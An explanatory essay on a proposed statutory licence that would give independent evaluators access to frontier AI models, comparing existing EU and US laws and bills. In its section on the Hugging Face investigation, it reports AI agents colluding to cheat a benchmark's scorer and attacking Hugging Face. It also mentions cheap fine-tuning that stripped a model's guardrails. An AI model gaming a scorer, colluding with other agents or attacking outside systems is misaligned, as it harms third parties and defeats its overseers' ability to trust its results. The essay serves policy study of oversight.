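# A statutory licence giving independent safety evaluators access to frontier AI models

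## What a compulsory licence is and what outside evaluators lack today

A compulsory licence is a legal permission to use someone else's property without their consent, in return for a payment set by a statute or a tribunal. Legislatures have created such licences mostly for patents and copyright. A statutory licence for AI safety evaluators would let outside organisations approved by a public body test a frontier AI model on terms fixed by law, whether or not the company that trained it agreed. This licence exists only as a design. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, and the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 both compel access for evaluators, but not through a licence. The idea is also separate from the debate over compulsory licences for training data, which would give AI developers a right to use other people's books, songs and pictures.

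### Models, weights and depths of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer is the company that trains and controls it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, copy or alter the model, so the leading US developers guard the weights of their best models closely. Customers use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send queries to the developer's computers and receive answers without getting the weights.

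Outside evaluators test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as whether a model can break into computer systems or deceive its overseers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can read the intermediate values that the model computes and train the model further to change its behaviour.

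Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin. A black-box tester sees the refusal and can try other wordings. A grey-box tester may also see how close the model came to answering. A white-box tester can train the model to stop refusing and find out what it can explain. How much each level improves a test is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task. For Charnock and colleagues, access also includes the time testers are given and information about the model (its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own test results).

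### A drug, a song and four parts

In March 2012 India's patent office allowed Natco, an Indian drug maker, to produce sorafenib, a cancer medicine on which the German company Bayer held the patent. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment. Natco could charge no more than 8,880, and had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6% of its net sales, which an appeal board later raised to 7%. Indian law let any interested party apply for a compulsory licence once three years had passed since the patent was granted, on the ground that the patent holder was not meeting the public's reasonable needs, was charging too much or was not working the invention in India. Natco had first asked Bayer for an ordinary licence, without success.

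The copyright example is more routine. In the United States, once a songwriter has allowed one recording of a song to go on sale, anyone else may record and sell a cover version without the songwriter's permission. The new performer may rearrange the song to suit their own style but may not change its basic melody or character. They must serve notice before distributing the recording, report sales, and pay a rate set by a panel of three federal judges. In 2023 that rate was 12 cents per copy for a song of up to five minutes. Congress created this licence in 1909, and using it requires no hearing and no finding that the songwriter did anything wrong.

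Both licences have the same four parts. The first is a permission that covers some uses but not others (a cover version, but not a copy of someone else's recording). The second is an eligibility rule, which depended on the patent holder's conduct in the Indian case and lets almost anyone qualify in the American one. The third is a price, and somebody with the power to set it. The fourth is a procedure, from the first notice or application to payment and appeal. The drafter of a licence for evaluators would have to specify all four: which tests on which models, by which organisations, for what fee, and before which authority.

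In these cases, the licensee needed nothing from the owner except freedom from a lawsuit. Natco had its own chemists and factory, and the invention was published in the patent. A band can learn a song by listening to it. An evaluator who wants to look inside a model on a developer's computers needs much more from the developer.

### What evaluators get by agreement

Today, outside evaluators need the developer's agreement to test anything beyond the public product. The developer also decides how deep the tests go, how long they last and what the evaluators may publish. For most of the field's short history, developers have granted little access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators receive inconsistent access, limited and often unverifiable information, and only days for work that might take weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK government's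 AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The timing of tests was also a problem, because evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss a lot. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which querying the model cannot reveal. Apollo Research has an interest here, since it wants to do the embedded work it recommends. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, because any evaluator who arrives just before release cannot test what happened during training.

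Access had begun to widen before autumn 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies approved what METR could disclose and had a "silent exit option".

Anthropic then went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. The team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic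 encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison holds for the desks and laptops but not for legal authority, which is the legislator's concern. A bank examiner is in the bank under a statute, and the bank cannot remove them.

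Even generous access terms leave the developer with a lot of control over what is published. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore has to take METR's word for most of the best evidence behind the estimate, and knows about the redactions only because METR was free to mention them.

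OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors with separate briefs: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's page, that METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

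Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment evaluations, which are OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member. It receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but it may disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives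 the complete findings and hears disputes.

The bar on publishing about internal-only models deserves more attention than the redactions. If much of the danger arises before release, as Apollo Research argues, then outsiders most lack results on unreleased models, and under this agreement those results go to a committee and not the public. Under Apollo Research's own agreement, according to the account Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest.

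Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic in offering such access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but judges that they fall short of the pledge. He allows that the pilots may lead to fuller access, and Transluce expects a second assessment with deeper access in early 2027. If that assessment never happens, Transluce will have no authority to appeal to. The METR team at Anthropic has better terms but is in the same position, because its access also depends on the company's consent.

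METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. The developers also supply access and computing power without charge. A statutory licence with the usual kind of royalty would therefore make evaluators pay for what they now get free, when they get it at all. The present system may not last. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

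### The Hugging Face investigation

The most revealing case so far is an investigation that followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted methods. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged messages through a shared software store and began working together to cheat the scoring system. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked.

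These facts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls it the only external investigation of the breach.

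OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions beforehand. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI says agents kept compromising its infrastructure after that date.

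The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may well have been sensible security, but it ruled out the most direct test, which is to put the model back into a similar situation and watch. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar episodes. METR interviewed nine researchers and eventually got nearly all the relevant transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and the training questions were out of scope.

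OpenAI had planned for two days of access but expanded it as the investigation went on. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they pointed out the gaps in their draft reports. OpenAI invited them back twice and added a further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping the first. It also raised the limit on how fast they could run their analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute and removed safety filters that had hindered them. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. METR credits this openness with much of the report's scientific value. A defender of voluntary access can fairly point to it, since a hostile developer under a legal order might have handed over only the first 285 transcripts.

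OpenAI had more control than the investigators over what was published. The investigators secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR says in summary that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes, which is some reassurance.

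In a footnote to the same report, METR explains that its work depends on good relations with companies. The investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it should not. But the prospect of losing access still affected how the investigators wrote, even though they were experienced and had no fee at stake. A legal right of access would relieve that pressure, provided it also covered the next investigation.

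## What existing laws and bills already require

Several laws and bills require developers to give outsiders access to their models or records. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it may demand. Illinois has enacted the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a provision in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would go further.

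The European law and the two proposals require developers to provide access. An ordinary compulsory licence does less, since it only stops the owner from suing the licensee. A legislator who wants a licence for evaluators therefore has to show what it would add to these duties.

| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | What the law requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
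| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Not stated, presumably the Commission | Whatever access the Commission specifies, up to weights and employee-level access | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, as the auditor's client | A yearly audit against the developer's own safety framework | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | The developer | The developer | A yearly audit, with access to materials, records, staff and systems | Bill |
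| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | The developer, from an accredited group | The developer, by implication | Continuing assessment, with similar access on request | Bill |
| Massachusetts S.3228 | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funds | A yearly audit and an evaluation every 120 days, with access to the most capable models | Passed by the Senate only |

### The European Commission's power

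Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, evaluate a model for two purposes. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risk", meaning harm on a European scale from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

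The EU AI Act describes access only briefly, saying that the Commission may request it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Before making one, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission set out the details of access on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 92 began to apply. Under Article 2(1) of the implementing regulation, each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum levels for response time and for the volume of queries that the developer's system must handle. Usage limits can determine how much a tester gets done. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI voluntarily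 raised the limit on the investigators' analysis tenfold, whereas the Commission could require a sufficient limit in its decision.

The forms of access listed in Article 2(2) are API access, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is in use. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and for more than that. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. On paper, this covers everything from black-box to white-box testing, and it exceeds the access Anthropic has granted METR by agreement.

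The Commission may not be entitled to every kind of access on the list in every case, however, because access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A developer could resist handing over weights if queries alone would answer the Commission's question. It could also argue that an implementing regulation cannot enlarge the law it implements, and that Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but neither weights nor employee accounts. That argument looks weak, because "further appropriate technical means" is broad wording, but it may well end up in court. The phrase "access to model weights" also leaves open whether a copy may leave the developer's computers, so the Commission would have to address that in the conditions of each decision.

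Unreleased models are a larger problem. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so Article 92 would probably not have covered it, however dangerous it was. If Apollo Research is right that much of the risk arises before release, Article 92, Europe's strongest access power, applies too late to address that risk.

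The Commission alone chooses the experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list from the replies, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure in the EU's financial rules. A developer may object in writing that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria, but it cannot nominate a replacement. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's articles on access and experts specify who pays the experts, though the option of using the financial rules suggests that the Commission does, as it would for other contractors. The articles also provide no payment to the developer for opening its systems, whereas Bayer got a royalty from Natco.

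### Two duties in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, which describes the bill as part of a wider framework called the Great American AI Act. The bill's text dates from 22 July 2026. It has not become law, and it will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027.

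The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it classifies developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million over the previous three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Very large developers must meet both sets of duties.

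Section 4(c) applies to large developers, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and handle catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party every year to audit whether they have followed it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

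An audit of this kind checks only whether the developer kept to its own framework. If the developer has promised to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor finds out whether it ran the test and acted on the result as promised. Section 4(c) does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was any good. An auditor may therefore find it hard to show that using the model is "reasonably necessary", since the developer's records will often be enough to establish whether a test took place.

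Section 5 requires an assessment of whether the precautions are adequate. Under section 5(b), a very large developer must retain an "independent verification organization", an outside body accredited by the Commerce Department, to assess its framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards on a continuing basis. The assessment covers the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release, so it would include the unreleased models that the European definition seems to miss. The evaluator decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

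The evaluator must judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is difficult with present methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. But having to make this judgement also strengthens the evaluator's claim to access, because an organisation that must judge whether safeguards work has a good reason to try to break them.

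Section 5(e) requires the developer to provide timely access on request to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. It allows security and confidentiality rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Section 4(c) is looser because it lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and insist on review at its own premises, without expressly requiring these restrictions to be reasonable. In a section 5 assessment, the evaluator must describe in its report any material limit on its access, which gives the developer some reason not to impose one.

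Neither section mentions weights, fine-tuning or even the ability to query a model. "Systems" may well include the models, and an evaluator could argue that testing them is reasonably necessary for judging the safeguards. A developer could reply that its own test results and interviews are enough. The European Commission's regulation avoids much of this dispute by naming weights and hosting infrastructure. If Congress wants evaluators to have white-box access, it would be safer to write that into the bill than to rely on the word "systems".

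Access under section 5 might also take a long time to arrive. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for accrediting evaluators, and would then have to accredit some. The developer's duty would begin up to a year after the department accredits the first organisation with capacity to do the work. Even without delays, the first assessment could come a year and a half or more after enactment. If no organisation qualifies, the duty would never begin. The drafters seem aware of this problem, because the U.S. House bill also requires yearly reports to Congress on how many accredited evaluators exist and whether they can meet demand.

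Smaller organisations could take part as subcontractors, since an accredited evaluator may hire specialists for parts of an assessment. For example, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models could examine those without running the whole assessment. It would take on the same obligations for its share of the work, but it could take part only if the developer had hired an accredited evaluator and that evaluator then hired the laboratory.

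### The states

Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later. The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which says that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. The developer hires the auditor.

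This audit, like the one in section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, checks a developer against its own published framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest for that reason. It still supports the law, which it expects to encourage the growth of auditing expertise and standards, but warns that audits will achieve little unless developers publish concrete commitments. Some frameworks say only that the company "may" seek expert input. An auditor cannot find that a developer has violated such a statement, so a developer that expects an audit has a motive to write more of them.

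California does not require audits. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which is in force, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, but says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 53 does little to help outside evaluators gain access to developers' systems, though the disclosures may help them decide what to request.

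Massachusetts could go much further. On 24 July 2026, the state Senate approved AI rules as part of a large borrowing package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026), numbered S.3228 (MAPC, *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary*, 2026). The changes the Senate adopted include amendment 471, on independent verification (state senator Will Brownsberger's website, *Economic Development Bill*).

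The amendment separates auditing from evaluation. Each large developer would have to hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. At least every 120 days, it would also need at least one third party to evaluate its models for each category of catastrophic risk and for their ability to automate AI research. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report and state any disagreement with it. Several evaluators could divide the work if together they covered all of it.

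The Massachusetts Senate text settles the question of access that the FRONTIER Act leaves open by giving the evaluator access to the developer's "most capable frontier models", which may well be unreleased. The developer must also give reasonable answers to the evaluator's relevant questions. But the amendment does not specify how deep the access goes. A developer might offer only an API account, and an evaluator who wanted to retrain the model to remove its refusals would have to show that the retraining was reasonably necessary.

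The developer would normally pay the evaluator at "reasonable market rates" and without conditions on the result. The amendment requires the state attorney general to provide government money or arrange pooled funding for evaluators, if the legislature appropriates the funds, and the developer pays directly only where no such source exists. This is the most serious attempt in any of these texts to loosen the financial tie between an evaluator and the company it tests, but nobody has promised the appropriation.

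The provision may not become law. When the Senate approved the package in July, it still had to be negotiated with the House. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic had split from other technology companies over the proposal. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reported on 17 November that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills. Any bill that does not reach the governor before the term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. The amendment sets 1 January as the start date for audits and evaluations, so even if it passes in time, the largest developers would have almost no notice unless negotiators change the date.

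### Who can start an evaluation

None of these laws and bills lets an evaluator begin an evaluation on its own initiative, even if it has the right skills, good security and a well-founded worry about a particular model. In Europe, the right of access belongs to the Commission, and an expert can use it only after the Commission has decided to evaluate a model and appointed that expert. Under the American measures, an evaluator has no rights until a developer hires it.

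Natco applied for its compulsory licence itself rather than being appointed. Under a similar licence for AI, any accredited evaluator that met the conditions in the law could claim access to a frontier model, and could choose which model to test and what to look for.

The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the difference between the FRONTIER Act and a licence. If the Act had been in force in July 2026, and if the incident counted as a "critical safety incident", the Commerce Department could have ordered an extra assessment under section 5(h). But OpenAI would still have hired the evaluator, or the department would have turned to an organisation already accredited. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research could only have offered their services. Under a licence, they could have filed a claim that included the questions about training and safeguards that OpenAI's agreement left out.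 It is unclear whether they could then have run a model that OpenAI had encrypted.

There are good reasons to prefer appointment. A public body can direct scarce evaluators to the models it is most concerned about and limit how many people handle a company's secrets. An evaluator with a continuing engagement also learns how the company works, whereas each new claimant would have to learn this anew. Developers would have a fair complaint if every accredited organisation could demand weeks of staff time whenever it liked.

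Letting developers appoint their evaluators has a serious weakness, though, because it gives evaluators a reason to please them. METR's investigators admitted that the prospect of future access affected how they wrote, even though they took no fee. Section 5 would give evaluators a fee to lose too, and it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator with a more accommodating one. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives evaluators a reason to be strict, because they can lose their accreditation if models they have verified turn out to be unsafe, but that threat is more distant than losing the next contract. The European system avoids this pressure but depends on one institution's willingness to act.

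Congress could combine the two approaches. Section 5(h) already lets the Commerce Department order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. A licence could give other accredited evaluators the right to do this without an order, while the developer's own evaluator continued the regular assessments.

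## Finding out what blocks the evaluator: permission, possession or cooperation

A compulsory licence only stops the owner from suing. To see whether one would help with a proposed test of a model, a legislator can ask what more the evaluator could do if the developer gave up every right to sue. If the evaluator could do a lot more, it lacks permission, and a licence would help. If it still could not begin, it lacks possession of something, such as the weights, or the developer's cooperation, such as engineers who will run the model and answer questions.

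The obstacle an evaluator faces depends mainly on how far the developer has released the model. A promise not to sue would help somewhat if the evaluator has already downloaded the weights, and a good deal if the evaluator is testing a public service under restrictive terms. It would not help if the developer has kept the model to itself.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers, including Meta and Alibaba, have published the weights of some of their models. An evaluator with a copy and enough computing power has white-box access without further help from the developer. The only possible obstacle is the licence that comes with the download.

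The licence is often no obstacle. Alibaba's Qwen models mostly carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Other licences are more restrictive. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected the terms of several developers. Meta barred users of Llama 2 from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, a ban it lifted with Llama 3.1. Cohere's policy for its Aya Expanse model prohibited generating outputs commercially to "benchmark" modified versions of the model. That could apply to a paid evaluator who retrains the model to remove its refusals and then measures what it can do.

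Henderson and Lemley doubt that such terms bind many people. If the developer has no copyright in the weights, its licence is at best an ordinary contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. An evaluator who got the weights from someone else may not have agreed to it. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. A promise not to sue would therefore mostly remove legal doubt, which matters more to an organisation with lawyers and insurers than to a hobbyist.

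The promise would not remove every legal risk, because models sometimes memorise passages from the books and articles they are trained on. The US Copyright Act does not settle whether the weights then count as a copy of the work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a court might find the work "fixed" in the weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. Downloading the model could then mean copying the work, and the developer cannot waive the author's rights. Congress could remove this risk by protecting evaluators against claims from anyone, not just the developer.

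### A public service with restrictive terms

When an evaluator has only the chatbot or the API, the terms of service matter more. In the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, Google forbade attempts to "extract or replicate the underlying models", and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned reverse engineering and automated tools. A safety test can look much like the conduct these terms are meant to stop, because it may involve thousands of automated queries, requests for dangerous information and repeated attempts to get around refusals.

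Some companies have used their terms against people who probed their models. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. While researchers were investigating whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, Midjourney's terms warned that it would "come find" users whose knowing infringement cost it money. Midjourney removed the warning after researchers complained that it would deter them.

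With clear permission, an evaluator could do more through a public API than try different wordings. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers retrain a model on their own examples without holding the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's service and got a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails. An evaluator could use the same method as part of a test.

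But a developer can end such a test without suing, by closing the evaluator's account. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, account suspensions were the only penalty any developer had imposed for breaking its terms. A developer that promises not to sue can still suspend accounts, so a useful licence would also have to forbid it from closing or slowing an evaluator's account because of permitted testing.

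Strictly speaking, this extra rule is a small access duty, since it makes the developer keep serving a customer it does not want. It is easy to justify because the developer already sells the service to the public and the evaluator can pay the ordinary price. The rule would not entitle the evaluator to anything that other customers do not get, such as raw chains of thought or a version without safety filters.

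### Models the developer has kept to itself

If OpenAI had promised never to sue anyone for testing the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the promise would not have helped METR's investigators. OpenAI had the only copy of the weights, which it had encrypted, and no public service ran the model. Only someone with a leaked or stolen copy could use such a promise, and few legislators would want to write a law for that person.

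Patents and songs do not raise this problem, because publication comes before the licence. A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and gets the exclusive right in return. The US licence for cover versions, in section 115 of the Copyright Act, applies only to songs already released, so a band cannot use it to demand an unreleased demo from a songwriter. A compulsory licence for unreleased weights would cover material that has not been made public.

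Even a full copy of the weights might not be enough. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the developer gives the model), operational controls and records, and the people who build and run it. Henderson and Lemley think that someone with the weights can usually rewrite the software needed to run them, though very small differences sometimes affect whether the model works as expected. Rewriting the software would not give an evaluator the other components, such as the data, the system prompts and the operational records.

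The components an evaluator needs depend on the question it is asking. The weights and a large computer may be enough to test whether a model can help design a toxin. But to find out whether the developer would notice its agents attacking another company, the evaluator needs the monitoring system, its logs and somebody who can explain them. The developer has to cooperate, possibly for months, rather than just hand over a file. Permission to use the weights would not oblige the developer to cooperate in this way.

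### Whether anyone owns the weights

A drafter who copied section 115 would meet a further difficulty. That section licenses a copyright, and model weights may not have one.

In the United States, the main argument against copyright in weights is that copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his machine had created on its own. A federal appeals court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, according to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg (2026). Henderson and Lemley apply similar reasoning to weights. People choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and nobody decides what any particular number should be. They add that weights are functional, and US copyright does not protect a procedure or a method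 of operation.

There are respectable arguments that copyright does protect weights. The appeals court did not rule out copyright in works that people make with the help of AI, and it left open how much the AI may contribute. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship of the weights. Developers can also point to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, which US courts protect even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports no settled precedent on weights, though it considers copyright unlikely.

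A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. This argument is weaker, since developers own little of that data and US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. It would also help the authors who are suing AI companies, because they already contend that models contain their works.

European law offers another route, a special right for those who invest heavily in a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that a file of weights could qualify, as a collection of separate numbers that somebody finds valuable. But the EU's Court of Justice counts only money spent on collecting existing material, not on creating it, and training looks much more like creating the numbers than collecting them. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, which excludes the American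 companies that train most frontier models.

In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against a company whose app used a model nearly identical to Douyin's to turn users into cartoon characters. *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair-competition law but not copyright law.

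American developers clearly have trade secret protection. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the two general requirements, that the company keeps the information secret and that the information is valuable because it is secret. Closely guarded weights meet both, and system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work may also meet them. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, considers trade secrecy the only form of intellectual property that protects weights. Companies are relying more on trade secret claims in court, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

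In the United States, the arguments against copyright in model weights are stronger than those for it, but a drafter need not settle the question. The law could name the permitted acts, such as querying, retraining and publishing results, and bar every claim based on them, whether in copyright, contract, trade secrecy or unfair competition. A law that licensed only the copyright might give evaluators permission they never needed and still leave them exposed to the other claims.

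### Europe's crisis licence and the know-how gap

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) is the strongest recent evidence on what a compulsory licence leaves out. It lets the European Commission grant Union-wide compulsory patent licences during a declared crisis and set the payment for them. The Commission may do so only as a last resort, when voluntary agreements and other means could not secure the products needed in a reasonable time.

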